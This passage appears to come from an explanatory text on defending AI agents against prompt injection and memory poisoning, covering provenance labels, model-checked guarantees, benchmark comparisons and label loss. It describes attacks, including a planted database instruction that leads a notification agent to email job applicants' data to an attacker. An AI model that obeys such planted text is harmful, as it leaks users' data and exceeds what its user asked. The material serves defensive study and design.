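Louck's system, TMA-NM, assigns each item's authority when the item enters memory, based on the channel it arrived through and never on its content. Text from the user or a trusted tool may cause actions, an agent's own notes may inform actions but not cause them, and outside text has no authority. Anything an agent or tool makes from outside text keeps the outside label. Before a sensitive action, the harness finds the value that matters, such as the payee of a transfer. If untrusted memory supplied that value, the action goes ahead only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user approves the action. The user's approval works once, for that tool, value and amount,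 so nobody can change the payee afterwards.

Louck wrote a formal model of this design and tested it with a *model checker*, a program that works through every situation the model can reach. With three memory slots, at most two sessions and two required confirmations, the model could reach 3,270 situations. No untrusted item caused a sensitive action in any of them without the confirmations or a fresh approval. When Louck removed the labels, or let the gate decide from a text's content or its recorded parents, the checker found cases where one did.

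That result covers only a very small memory. To extend it, Louck had the checker confirm that every step from a safe state leads to another safe state, then argued by hand that the same reasoning holds for any number of entries and sessions. The argument is plausible, but the checker verified only the small version.

The guarantee also assumes that the harness labels each text correctly when it arrives and checks every sensitive action. Trusted tools must prove their identity with keys or tokens that no attacker holds, and no one but the user may control the channel through which the user gives approval. The guarantee does not require the language model to resist deception, because the check happens outside the model.

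The harness still has to know where the model's text came from. In the formal model, a paraphrase changes an item's wording and leaves its origin label in place. A real agent, however, writes a new note, and the harness has to work out that the note came from the web page. So the theorem shows that the rule is safe if the labels are right, but it assumes that the problem of influence is already solved. Louck acknowledges part of this gap. For example, an agent could piece together a payee from several fragments in its context, and TMA-NM might not connect the result with its sources.

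In tests with eight models, Louck compared TMA-NM with simplified versions of other defences.

| Defence | Direct attacks that succeeded | Laundered attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring the content | 0% | 68% |
| Following recorded parents | 0% | 47% |
| Labels within a single session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Louck wrote the versions of the rival defences used in the comparison, and the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The version of CaMeL and FIDES treats everything in memory as clean, so it was bound to fail a test of poisoned memory. Comparing TMA-NM with no defence is more informative. TMA-NM blocked all 192 attempts by each route and allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources confirmed. Each decision took about a millionth of a second.

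TMA-NM covers the memory of a single agent, and Louck leaves shared memory to other work. Alice could apply the same rule to her directory, but one harness would have to see everything all three agents read and write.

### When almost everything is untrusted

Labels spread quickly under the cautious rule. As with Biba's rules, a single web page can make the notes, the code and finally the approval untrusted, so the harness would soon refuse every release, including the good ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion* and notes that labels become useless once every piece of data carries all of them. FIDES's simple version had the same problem on a small scale and completed only 20% of the Slack tasks.

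Alice therefore needs a controlled way to raise a text's authority. The text's own contents must never raise it, and an agent that has only read the text shouldn't be able to raise it either. A person or system with the right to raise it must do so, ideally for one text and one use.

The simplest choice is to ask a person. The harness shows Alice the exact command and the page it came from, and her approval covers only that command. This works if she gets a few such requests a week. In Louck's tests, every legitimate action based on an unconfirmed outside value needed approval, which could easily mean dozens of requests a day in a project that relies heavily on the web.

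Trusted sources can take over some of this work. When Louck prevented them from confirming values, TMA-NM still stopped every attack, but the share of tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The sources have to be independent. Louck also tested an attacker who controlled two trusted sources with the same supplier. A harness let through 67% of attacks when it counted the sources separately and none when it counted them as one. Two compromised sources that were independent still defeated the check 67% of the time, so Louck suggests requiring three for irreversible actions.

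FIDES can also limit how much an untrusted text can convey. For example, a separate model reads the emails and may answer only yes or no to "is there a meeting request?" An attacker can make the answer wrong, but can't fit a command into it. A choice from a list of eight options conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which is also too little for most attacks. The policy can let the agent act on such an answer even though its source is untrusted. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few tasks needed it, so they give no figures for how well it works.

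A checker can also be a program or a model. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes one for private data. Labels cautiously track every record that might have influenced an outgoing message, and a checking model compares the message with those records and returns a single word, SAFE or BLOCKED. This arrangement could in principle clear harmless notes too, but letting the checker clear commands would not be safe, because planted text might mislead it as well.

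Ordinary rules handle most cases in Alice's project. When an untrusted note names a library, the authority to install it comes from her list of approved libraries. The reviewer's approval may raise the code's authority enough for a release, but for nothing else. Alice accepts some risk here, since text in the code could have influenced the reviewer. No rule raises the set-up command's authority, so the command stays blocked until she looks at it.

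### How labels get lost

A label protects a reader only if it arrives with the text. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that the label can be lost between two agents even when both run CaMeL. A user asked a system of three agents to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. The attacker had planted an instruction in the applicants' database to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both correctly treated the planted text as data. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

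The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each request one field for instructions and another for data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction field, and the labels travel with the data. Across five models, planted attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The small improvement from 0.2% to zero matters because every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL used the route that multi-CaMeL blocks, and an attacker who knew about that route would presumably aim there. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

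Files lose their labels even more easily. Suppose the harness keeps labels in a database indexed by file path. If the coder copies `notes.md` to `docs/payments.md` with a shell command, the new path has no entry, and a poorly designed harness would record only the coder as the author. Labels can also be lost when Alice moves the project to another machine or switches to a different memory product, because most export formats include only the text and perhaps a date.

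MemLineage puts the label inside the signed entry, so the two can move together to a new store. The new store then needs the writers' public keys and the parent entries, and both stores must use the same definition of "trusted", since a tool that one company trusts may be unknown to another. Ouyang and Hou also keep the log on a single machine and leave sharing it between machines for later work.

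Louck tested keeping the labels outside the store, in the harness's own record. The store was Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to extract facts and rewrite what it has stored. Attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without a defence and in none with TMA-NM. With TMA-NM, the harness allowed 95 of 96 legitimate actions, the same number as without a defence. Keeping the labels in the harness protects them when the store rewrites its contents, but it doesn't protect against text leaving by a path the harness doesn't monitor.

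Some labels will go missing whatever Alice does, so it matters how the harness treats unlabelled text. If it trusts that text, moving the project to a new store that loses the labels makes every poisoned note trusted at once. If it treats the text as external, many legitimate actions will fail on the first day, and Alice will have to restore trust to the files she needs one at a time.
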